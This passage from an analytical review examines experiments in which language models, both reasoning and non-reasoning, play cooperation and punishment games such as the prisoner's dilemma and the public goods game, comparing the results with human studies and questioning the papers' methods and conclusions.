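Li and Shirado then compared five reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, again with 100 trials for each model in each game. Besides the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs, they compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with extended thinking on and off.

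Three of the six games measure cooperation: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the dictator game. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and chooses how many to give to its partner, who has none and makes no decision. In the table below, the ordinary model's result comes before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

| Models | Dictator game: average gift, out of 100 points | Prisoner's dilemma: trials with cooperation, out of 100 | Public goods game: trials with a contribution, out of 100 |
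|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all fifteen comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games. Li and Shirado report that both of Claude's drops in the two-option games were statistically significant, but their test is only approximate when so few trials end in defection. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.06 for the public goods game. Claude's smaller gifts in the dictator game are better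 evidence that reasoning affected its behavior.

DeepSeek-V3 is a different kind of exception because it lacks the sort of reasoning training that R1 received, yet it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Later models also defected with or without reasoning. However, DeepSeek-V3's agents managed the GovSim fishery almost perfectly in Curvo and colleagues' study. Managing a shared stock well and giving up points in a one-off game are evidently separate dispositions.

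The dictator game helps show why reasoning models cooperated less. o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 trials, and its average gift of 42.0 points, with a standard deviation of 18.3, implies that it split the points evenly in the other 84. It therefore shared equally in 84% of dictator games but cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas. A purely selfish model would have given nothing in the dictator game. One difference between the games is that a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma can end with nothing while the partner leaves with 300 points, whereas the partner in a dictator game can't exploit anyone. Part of o1's defection may therefore have come from low expectations of its partner. Fear of exploitation can't explain the change in Qwen3-30B, whose dictator-game gifts fell from 50 points to about 10.

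In the dictator game, a player obviously ends up with more points by keeping them, yet GPT-4o split its points equally in 99% of trials. It was being generous there, and probably in the other games too. This is some evidence against the explanation that the ordinary models contributed because they hadn't worked out that keeping their points would leave them with more.

### Punishment moved in both directions

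The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a partner with 100 points offers the model a share. The model names the lowest offer it would accept, and if the offer is below that, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points, which were doubled, and the partner has given nothing back. In third-party punishment, the model has seen one participant take 50 points from another but gain only 30. In both punishment games, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

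| Models | Ultimatum game: average lowest acceptable offer | Second-party: trials with punishment, out of 100 | Third-party: trials with punishment, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
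| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Of the norm-enforcement measures, only second-party punishment fell consistently with reasoning, although Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement as well as cooperation. Reasoning lowered third-party punishment in three model pairs and raised it slightly in the other two. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen showed a statistically significant drop in the amount demanded, while DeepSeek-R1 demanded more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Li and Shirado acknowledge this variation in the body of the paper.

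The punishment results also conflict with the description of reasoning models as individually rational. A player who cares only about its own points and expects no further rounds never gives up points to punish. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but in all 100 trials it gave up points to punish a thief who had taken nothing from it. It also gave away more than a quarter of its points in the dictator game. R1 acted as if there were a norm against taking from others, but none requiring it to contribute.

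GPT-4o did roughly the opposite. It cooperated almost every time, but it punished partners who had just failed to return a gift in only 13% of trials. Of the ten models, only o1 punished such partners less. A group of GPT-4o agents might therefore face the second-order dilemma and have little defence against a member who kept its points. The third experiment included such members in its groups.

### How much of the drop came from reasoning

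Li and Shirado always listed the cooperative choice as Option A, which in the second- and third-party games was to punish. They name this as a limitation, because language models can favour an answer for its position in the list. If models without reasoning tend to pick the first option, and reasoning weakens that tendency, reasoning would appear to reduce both cooperation and punishment.

This is a real possibility for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose Option A in 396 of its 400 trials across the four games. It is a poor explanation for GPT-4o, which chose A in 95 or more trials in three games but only 13 in the fourth. It is also a poor explanation for DeepSeek-V3, which mostly chose B in the cooperation games and A in the punishment games. The dictator game has no lettered options, and gifts still fell in all five pairs. Reasoning therefore reduced giving in these models, but the fixed order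 of options leaves the size of some drops in the lettered games uncertain.

Separately released models such as GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B are better tests because the study ran each model with extended thinking off and on. With it on, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 96% for Claude and from 100% to 0% for Qwen. Switching on reasoning can therefore end cooperation in one model and barely change it in another, so the effect must depend on some property of the model besides the amount of reasoning.

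The wording of the games makes the results harder to interpret. Li and Shirado told the models that strategies, trust and future interaction were all uncertain. They write that the models therefore decide as if more rounds may follow. If more rounds may follow, defection is not clearly the selfish choice.

Suppose that all four players in the public goods game follow grim trigger, so that one failure to contribute ends all contributions. A player who keeps its points gains 50 now (250 instead of 200) and loses 100 in every later round (100 instead of 200). With δ again as the chance of another round after the current one, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so contributing is at least as good when

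100 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 50,

which means δ ≥ 1/3. For the prisoner's dilemma the threshold is 1/2, as before.

A selfish model could therefore sensibly contribute if it thought another round was at least one-third likely and expected the others to react in this way. The prompt didn't give the odds of another round or any information about the other players. A model that reasoned its way to keeping its points had to assume that the game was one-shot or that nobody would reciprocate. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning biases models toward individual rationality. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that most of these models, when they reasoned, settled on the pessimistic or short-term reading of an ambiguous situation.

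### Ten rounds in mixed groups

A model that withholds contributions might be making better decisions, as reasoning models do in other tasks. Li and Shirado tested this by having groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Each group had zero to four o1 agents, with GPT-4o agents in the remaining places, and each combination played 100 times. Every agent received a fresh 100 points each round and afterwards learned the others' choices and everyone's earnings.

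All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate and finished with an average of 3,932 points. All-o1 groups, whose contribution rate stayed near 20%, finished with an average of 740.

The figures that Li and Shirado call total payoffs seem to be net gains, meaning what each group earned beyond the points it received. They can't be total payoffs, because even four players who never contribute keep 400 points a round between them, or 4,000 over ten rounds, and 740 is far below that. Each contribution of 100 points becomes 200, a gain of 100 for the group, so the largest possible gain is 400 a round, or 4,000 over the game. On this reading, GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and o1 groups 18.5%, which matches their contribution rates.

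The size of the effect depends on whether the points groups started each round with are included. GPT-4o groups gained more than five times as many points as o1 groups, but with the starting points included, their total was about 67% higher (7,932 versus 4,740).

Within a mixed group, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, especially in the early rounds. The payoff rule explains why. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pool, whoever paid into it, so an agent that kept its 100 points ends the round exactly 100 points ahead of one that contributed. With contribution rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, as in the one-shot games, the expected earnings in the first round are:

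| o1 agents in the group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | – | 784 |
| 1 | 158 | 234 | 708 |
| 2 | 120 | 196 | 632 |
| 3 | 82 | 158 | 556 |
| 4 | – | 120 | 480 |

In each mixed group, an o1 agent earns 76 points more than a GPT-4o agent. But replacing a GPT-4o agent with an o1 agent lowers the earnings of each of the other three members by 38 points, while the o1 agent earns only 38 more than the agent it replaced. Choosing a model is therefore also a social dilemma, because o1 earns more in any single seat whatever the other three agents are, but the group earns most when all four are GPT-4o.

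o1's lead shrank as the rounds went on, because each model moved toward the other. GPT-4o contributed less when it had o1 partners, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more of them. o1 contributed somewhat more when it had GPT-4o partners. The decline was the stronger of the two. In groups with two agents of each kind, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o's withdrawal also cost anyone still contributing, since these agents had no way to punish a particular free-rider.

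The all-o1 groups changed little, which may be the most telling result here. From the second round on, Li and Shirado told each agent that it would play again with the same group, which gave o1 a reason to consider the future. It still contributed only about a fifth of the time. An agent with three such partners sees, on average, fewer than one of them contribute in any round, and a lone contributor loses 50 points. Low contributions can therefore persist even among agents who would all prefer a cooperative group. But a far-sighted agent might have tried contributing for a few rounds to see whether the others followed, and average contributions showed no such recovery over the ten rounds.

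Li and Shirado used only GPT-4o and o1 in the repeated game, and these two models were near opposite ends of the range in the one-shot results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking contributed 93 times in 100 in the one-shot game, so it would presumably have harmed its groups much less than o1 did.

### Do people cooperate less when they think?

The title *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* alludes to *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, a 2012 paper in which Rand, Greene and Nowak argued that human intuition favours cooperation and that deliberation makes people more selfish. Li and Shirado present their language-model results as matching this pattern. In an earlier version of their paper, they report that o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds to respond and GPT-4o took 1.85.

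Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, calls the human hypothesis the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that cooperation tends to benefit people in daily life, where they usually meet the same partners again and those partners reciprocate, so it becomes a habit. In an anonymous game with strangers, however, defecting is more profitable. Someone who answers quickly will follow the habit, while someone who stops to think may notice the difference. The hypothesis therefore predicts less cooperation after deliberation only where defecting is more profitable.

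Rand, Greene and Nowak first observed that people who decided faster contributed more. Generous people might simply decide faster, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. In the version with college students, those under time pressure contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money. This figure excludes everyone who missed the time limit, including about half of those under pressure. When all participants are included, those under pressure contributed 49.4% on average and those told to wait contributed 40.8%, a difference of 8.6 points that was not statistically significant.

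Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated that experiment with 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories across 12 countries. Each person had $4 (or a similar amount in local money) and could put any part of it into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and split among four people. GPT-4o and o1 played the same game, apart from the choice of amounts. Overall, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more, the direction Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported.

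Excluding people who miss the deadline can create such a gap even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 70%, and the other half decide slowly and contribute 50%. Under time pressure, the slow half miss the deadline and are excluded, so the average is 70%. In the delay condition, nearly everyone waits as required, so both halves are included and the average is 60%. The comparison shows a 10-point effect, though nobody changed how much they contributed.

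In the replication, 65.9% of people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. So many late answers could also hide a real effect, but the instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, participants under pressure took about 11 to 15 seconds on average, and those told to wait took 22 to 34. Doubling the time people spent on the decision made no visible difference to how much they gave.

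Pooling more kinds of experiments gives a small effect at most. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants in total, that encouraged intuition or deliberation through time pressure and other methods. It found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defecting always pays more. Bouwmeester and colleagues note that, for the time-pressure studies alone, the estimated increase was 4.3 percentage points among people who obeyed the time limit and 1.3 points among all participants.

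Across a larger set of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 points. Six of those experiments used instructions to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without them, the effect fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. Besides making people think less, telling them to follow their emotions may suggest that the experimenter wants a warm-hearted answer. The reflection prompt that GPT-4o received has a similar weakness in the other direction, because "consider the outcomes" draws attention to the payoffs as well as asking for more thought.

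The human research therefore gives little support to the idea that reasoning models have reproduced a known human tendency. If deliberation does make people less cooperative, it does so by a point or two. Fifteen reasoning steps lowered GPT-4o's contribution rate by 63 points. The finding about models doesn't depend on the finding about people, though, and it partly avoids the problem that troubled the human studies. Li and Shirado could run the same model in both conditions and make it reason for as long as they wished. (When GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps they asked again until it complied, which discards some answers, but this happened only occasionally.)

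The experiments also differ in what the players knew. Bouwmeester and colleagues told people that they would personally lose money by contributing and that the interaction would end after they chose, so those who deliberated had little left to discover. The models had to work out the payoffs and were not told that the game would end.

Li and Shirado suggest two reasons why models might show the pattern more strongly. Developers train models on human feedback that favours prosocial answers, which could make cooperation the quick response. They also trace reasoning techniques to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and propose that reasoning models inherited a tendency to compete. The first explanation is plausible, but the second fits their first experiment less well, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell sharply when it only wrote out its steps, without the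 additional training that reasoning models undergo.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

General reasoning ability is different from how long someone thinks about a decision. Research on human intelligence finds that the effect of this ability on cooperation depends on whether the game repeats.

About half of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* found in a laboratory experiment that more intelligent people cooperate less often. It attributes this to their better grasp of features that would have been unfamiliar during human evolution, such as true anonymity. A simpler explanation would be that they more often notice that defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

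In repeated games the relation reverses. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, sorted people into otherwise similar groups with higher and lower intelligence scores, and had the members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Cooperation started at similar rates in both kinds of group, then rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), also reports a large positive effect of intelligence in the long run.

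People with high and low scores on the Raven test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, differed in their strategies as well as their outcomes. The blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015) quotes a passage from the study that puts the probability of always defecting above 50% for low scorers and statistically no different from zero for high scorers. About 67% of the high scorers' play and about 45% of the low scorers' play fitted grim trigger or tit for tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move. Players using either strategy cooperate with a cooperative partner and retaliate against a defector.

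When Proto and colleagues made another round less likely, so that the future mattered less, the difference in cooperation between high and low scorers disappeared, as would be expected if people weighed the immediate gain from defecting against the later loss. The two groups also started with similar cooperation rates, which suggests that high scorers weren't simply kinder, since a difference in generosity should have been visible from the first round.

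Older evidence covers more people but shows less about causes. The blog post *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017) describes Garett Jones's collection of 36 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma among American college students from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated more at colleges with higher average admission-test scores. These scores are averages for whole colleges rather than the players' own, and selective colleges differ from others in many ways, such as wealth and how well students know each other. The experiment by Proto and colleagues is more convincing because they formed the groups themselves.

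This research supports part of what Li and Shirado found. If more intelligent people defect more in one-shot games, it is not surprising that models with stronger reasoning do too, and we don't need a theory of intuition versus deliberation to explain the resemblance. But the research does not support extending the result to long relationships. Higher-scoring people who repeatedly faced the same kind of group learned to cooperate almost fully, whereas o1 agents stayed at about 20% cooperation.

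The two repeated games differed too much for the contrast to show that o1 reasons about the future worse than an intelligent person would. Proto and colleagues used pairs, so players could retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, and their participants improved over many rounds. o1 played ten rounds in groups of four and didn't know at the start that the game would repeat. A fair comparison would put reasoning models in pairs, tell them the odds of another round, and let them play for much longer.

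Among people, intelligence helps cooperation less when partners doubt each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players their partners' intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher-scoring players trusted their partners less when those partners had scored lower. A strong reasoner's cooperation thus depends partly on what it believes about its partner, and the models in these one-shot games had no information about their partners.

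## A public goods game with optional punishment and reward

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents reward or punish individual members of their group, whereas the agents in Li and Shirado's repeated game had no way to single out a free-rider. Each round, every agent also chose whether to join a group that had these sanctions. The experiment therefore tests both whether agents will pay for enforcement and whether they will submit to it.

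### The rules

Seven agents, all running on the same model, play fifteen rounds. Each round has up to three decisions:

1. Each agent joins either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into its own group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among that group's members.
3. Members of the sanctioning group see what the others contributed and can spend a further 20 tokens on sanctions, or keep them. A reward token costs the giver 1 and gives the recipient 1. A punishment token costs the giver 1 and takes 3 from the recipient.

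The agents can't talk to each other. Each one sees its own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone did. The program renumbers the agents every round, so they can punish a free-rider for what it has just done but can't track it from one round to the next. The prompt gives no goal, but the sample history in the paper lists the agent's rank in each round, which might encourage a model to compete.

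If all seven agents join one group, each token an agent contributes returns about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to that agent. The return rises to 0.53 in a group of three and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in its group would get back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributed, so it would profit from contributing everything. One o1-preview agent calculated that it could earn 52 tokens this way.

That is also what each agent earns under full cooperation. Seven contributions of 20 make a pool of 140, which grows to 224 and pays each agent 32. Adding the 20 unspent sanctioning tokens gives 52. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps its first 20 tokens and the second 20, for a total of 40. (The paper's description of the rules mentions the second 20 only for the sanctioning group, but the payoff records credit them to both groups.)

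A lone free-rider among six full contributors earns 67.4 tokens, about 15.4 more than the 52 it would earn by contributing. If each of the six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 49.4. Members can therefore make free-riding unprofitable while spending little each, provided enough of them punish.

Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so they can't raise the group's total. Every punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total. Average earnings per agent are therefore

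40 + 0.6c − 4p,

where c is the average contribution and p is the average number of punishment tokens that each agent assigns in a round.

### How people played it

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the game from an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes how 84 people played it for thirty rounds in sets of twelve. With all twelve in one group, a contributed token returned only 0.13 to the contributor, so the temptation to free-ride was even stronger than for the language models. A person alone in a group made no decision and earned 40, which ruled out the plan that the o1-preview agent considered.

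In the first round, only 36.9% of people chose the sanctioning group. Its members earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free group, because the high contributors punished heavily. Free-riders earned 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the sanction-free group.

Contributions in the sanction-free group then declined, and from round five its free-riders earned less than the high contributors in the sanctioning group. People moved to the sanctioning group, and by the last round 92.9% belonged to it and contributed an average of about 19 of their 20 tokens. Immediately after switching to the sanctioning group, 62.9% of people always punished someone, whereas a selfish player would have joined, contributed to avoid punishment, and left the punishing to others.

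People assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Gürerk found that a member who received a punishment token tended to raise their next contribution by about 0.44 tokens, while rewards had no reliable effect. In a separate experiment, each group had only one kind of sanction. Groups with punishment alone did as well as groups with both, but contributions in groups with rewards alone started fairly high and then fell to low levels.

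The human result has replicated reasonably well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, five of which met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group didn't earn significantly more in the last round than people outside it. Contributions also varied, with members of the sanctioning group giving an average of 10.7 tokens in the last round in Valencia and 19.8 in Zurich.

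### How the models played it

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four ordinary models and three reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted a decision as free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to join the sanctioning group | Free-riding decisions | Punishment tokens per reward token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
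| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

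Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. The paper's title calls reasoning models free-riders. That description fits o1-mini and o1-preview well, but o3-mini agents at low or medium effort usually contributed around half of their tokens and rarely or never free-rode.

The ordinary models didn't always earn more than the reasoning models. GPT-4o earned the most, averaging 48.1 tokens a round, followed by Llama with 46.8. But GPT-4o-mini earned only 41.4, less than o1-preview (43.5) and o3-mini at low effort (43.7). GPT-4o-mini also joined the sanctioning group less often than o3-mini did at medium or high effort.

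Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that the best ordinary models matched or exceeded human contributions, comparing Llama's 18.7 tokens with a human average of 18.3. However, the human average covers only people in the sanctioning group. People outside it contributed 2.9 tokens on average, and most people were outside it in the first round. The rates of choosing the sanctioning group also cover different periods. The human rate of 92.9% is from the last round, while Llama's 99.6% covers all fifteen. Llama agents joined the sanctioning group at once, whereas people moved to it after seeing that it was more profitable.

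Unlike people, the models also preferred reward to punishment. This preference is hard to interpret because agents have nobody to punish in a group where everyone contributes. One Llama agent decided to "reward all agents equally" to keep up the cooperative atmosphere. If all seven members do this, the rewards cancel out and nobody has gained anything by contributing. The rewards may still have signalled approval, but Llama's groups apparently didn't need material enforcement to stay cooperative.

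Every group consisted of copies of one model, and the ordinary models never free-rode, so it is unclear how these groups would treat a determined free-rider. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, GPT-4o usually declined to punish a partner who had returned nothing, which gives some reason to doubt that these groups would punish one.

### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed:

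- All four ordinary models became increasingly cooperative.
- o1-mini increasingly defected, left the sanctioning group and ended with contributions near zero.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort barely changed, holding to a middling contribution.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were unstable, moving back and forth between cooperation and defection.

The paper's examples show that agents could start alike and later diverge widely. A Llama agent, an o1-mini agent and an o3-mini agent at medium effort each contributed 10 tokens in the first round. The Llama and o1-mini agents gave nearly the same reason, that 10 balanced their own interest with the group's.

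The Llama agent raised its contribution to 18 by round three, partly to test whether the others would go higher, and to 20 by round six. The o3-mini agent gave 10 in all fifteen rounds. It saw that everyone else was also giving 10 and treated this as the group's norm. That norm is stable, but members of a group that follows it earn 46 tokens each per round and miss half the possible gain.

The o1-mini agent had joined the sanctioning group, where other members punished it so heavily that, by its own account, it finished the round with about −10.7 tokens. In round two it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing. In Gürerk's experiment, people who were punished early had a good reason to return later, because the sanctioning group became more profitable than the sanction-free one. Few o1-mini agents stayed in the sanctioning group to make it more profitable.

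An o1-preview agent also left for the sanction-free group, where it was guaranteed 40 tokens a round. It later returned, contributed everything and exchanged rewards with other members, earning 66 tokens in round nine. Cooperation then declined again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each of the two unstable models only once, so the pattern might not be typical of those models.

### The reasons agents gave

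Each agent wrote a short justification for every decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o label these texts with fifteen kinds of reason, such as fostering cooperation, avoiding risk or protecting a reputation. One text could receive several labels. For decisions about how much to contribute, the main results were:

| Reason | Increasingly cooperative models | Increasingly defecting model (o1-mini) |
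|---|---|---|
| Fostering cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Nash equilibrium or similar game-theoretic argument | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others' contributions | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any economic reason, including the two above | 86.4% | 92.0% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a divide between prosocial and self-interested reasoning. The last row complicates that description, because the cooperative models gave economic reasons nearly as often as o1-mini did, and 84.5% of their justifications mentioned maximising payoffs. The cooperative models differed from o1-mini in their explanations of how payoffs would rise. For example, a Llama agent argued that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff".

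That is false for a single round, because an agent in a full group loses most of each token it contributes. It could be true over several rounds if the others respond by contributing more or giving rewards, and the agent did mention influencing the others' decisions. Some of the ordinary models' cooperation may therefore have come from confusion about the payoffs and some from a reasonable expectation about how the group would react, but the labels don't distinguish between the two.

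When justifying its choice of group, o1-mini expressed a dislike of risk or complexity more often than the cooperative models did (36.7% compared with 5.8% for risk, and 27.3% compared with 0.4% for complexity). The sanction-free group may have appealed to o1-mini partly because it seemed safer and simpler.

These justifications are weak evidence about what caused the decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grouped the models by their contributions before comparing their reasons, and an agent that contributes nothing will naturally defend that choice. The labels also covered only the short explanation in each answer, not the longer reasoning that o1 and o3-mini do beforehand. One o1-preview agent explained why it should contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

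The prompt asked every model, including the ordinary ones, to write its reasoning before naming an amount. GPT-4o did so and never free-rode, whereas in Li and Shirado's one-shot game, writing out a few steps cut its contribution rate by more than half. Repetition and the chance of rewards probably changed which choice its reasoning favoured, although the two studies' prompts differ in many other ways.

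### More reasoning within one model

Comparing o3-mini at its three effort settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models, and the results go against the paper's headline finding. The last column of the table below is an estimate from the earnings formula given earlier.

| Reasoning effort | Runs | Average contribution | Decisions to give 15 or more | Decisions to give 5 or fewer | Average earnings per round | Estimated loss to punishment |
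|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 9.3 | 0% | 7.2% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 5 | 11.1 | 10.7% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| High | 1 | 12.6 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

At high effort, an average contribution of 12.6 should have produced earnings of 47.5 tokens. The agents got 37.0, which is less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Since punishment is the only thing in the game that destroys tokens, they must have assigned about 2.6 punishment tokens each per round. (GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, provides a check on this method: the formula predicts 48.2 tokens without punishment, and it earned 48.1.)

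With more reasoning, o3-mini's agents contributed more but earned less because they also punished more. A purely selfish player would leave punishment to others, but these agents spent heavily on it and got too little cooperation in return to cover the cost.

Heavy early punishment isn't necessarily a mistake. Lo Iacono and colleagues report that in the original human experiment, members of the sanctioning group averaged 36.7 tokens a round before round five and 47.1 afterwards. Over its whole run, o3-mini at high effort averaged about as little as people did in those costly early rounds.

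There was only one run at high effort, so it is unclear whether this would happen regularly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the single run to their budget, though it cost $8.39, not much more than the $7.16 for each of GPT-4o's five runs. Results changed in the same direction from low to medium effort, with five runs at each level: contributions were slightly higher and earnings were lower.

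### Punishment that doesn't help

Later experiments suggest that wasteful punishment is common among language models, not limited to o3-mini. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a ten-round public goods game for groups of four, with and without the option to punish. As before, a player could give up 1 point to remove 3 from another player. The option to punish significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment.

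The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Causation could run in either direction, since low contributions may provoke punishment. The comparison between games with and without the option to punish is better evidence that the option itself did harm. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found a possible reason in a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In the human studies Teo uses for comparison, adding punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. It lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of the middle sizes, members who contributed more received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. Only the largest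 model (32B parameters) tended to punish low contributors, and punishment brought no gain there either.

Teo's result is weak evidence that more capable models target their punishment better, because it comes from a single family of fairly small models. Neither study tests whether reasoning models also target it better. The one reasoning-trained model in Bin Tareaf's study completed too few runs of the public goods game to support a conclusion.

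In both studies, agents could not opt out of punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let their agents opt out, and the o1-mini agents mostly did. Opting out protects an agent from badly aimed punishment, but it also lets free-riders escape punishment they deserve.

### Would the results survive a different set-up?

All of the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The reasoning models' lower cooperation could therefore be due to something particular to how OpenAI trained o1 and o3-mini, though not to something shared by all OpenAI models, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini cooperated. Li and Shirado's results make an OpenAI-specific cause less likely, because they saw cooperation fall in reasoning models from several developers, though only in one-shot games.

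Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether their choice of numbers mattered. They ran the most cooperative model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the least cooperative, o1-mini, once under each of six changes to the rules: a multiplier of 1.2 or 2.5, weaker or more expensive punishment, and an endowment of 10 or 40 tokens. Across these changes, Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment, and o1-mini between 7% and 50%.

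The gap between these two models therefore doesn't depend on the original numbers. Oddly, o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% of its endowment to 7% when the multiplier was raised to 2.5, even though a higher multiplier reduces the contributor's net loss and increases the group's gain. With only one run, this could be chance. o1-mini's 50% came with the endowment of 10, where the fixed 5-token cut-off for free-riding is half the endowment, so the free-riding rates for that condition aren't comparable with the others.

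Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project, with an "Accountable Group" and an "Independent Group". Llama's behaviour stayed the same, but o1-mini's free-riding dropped from 69.3% of decisions to 45.7%. The researchers treat this as broadly the same tendency, although the change of wording alone cut free-riding by a third. Other models can be more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

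These checks show that Llama's advantage over o1-mini was not just a result of the multiplier or punishment cost the researchers picked. They are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because o1-mini was the most extreme of them and the checks did not include o3-mini, whose contributions rose with more reasoning.

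## Failure to share information when sharing costs nothing

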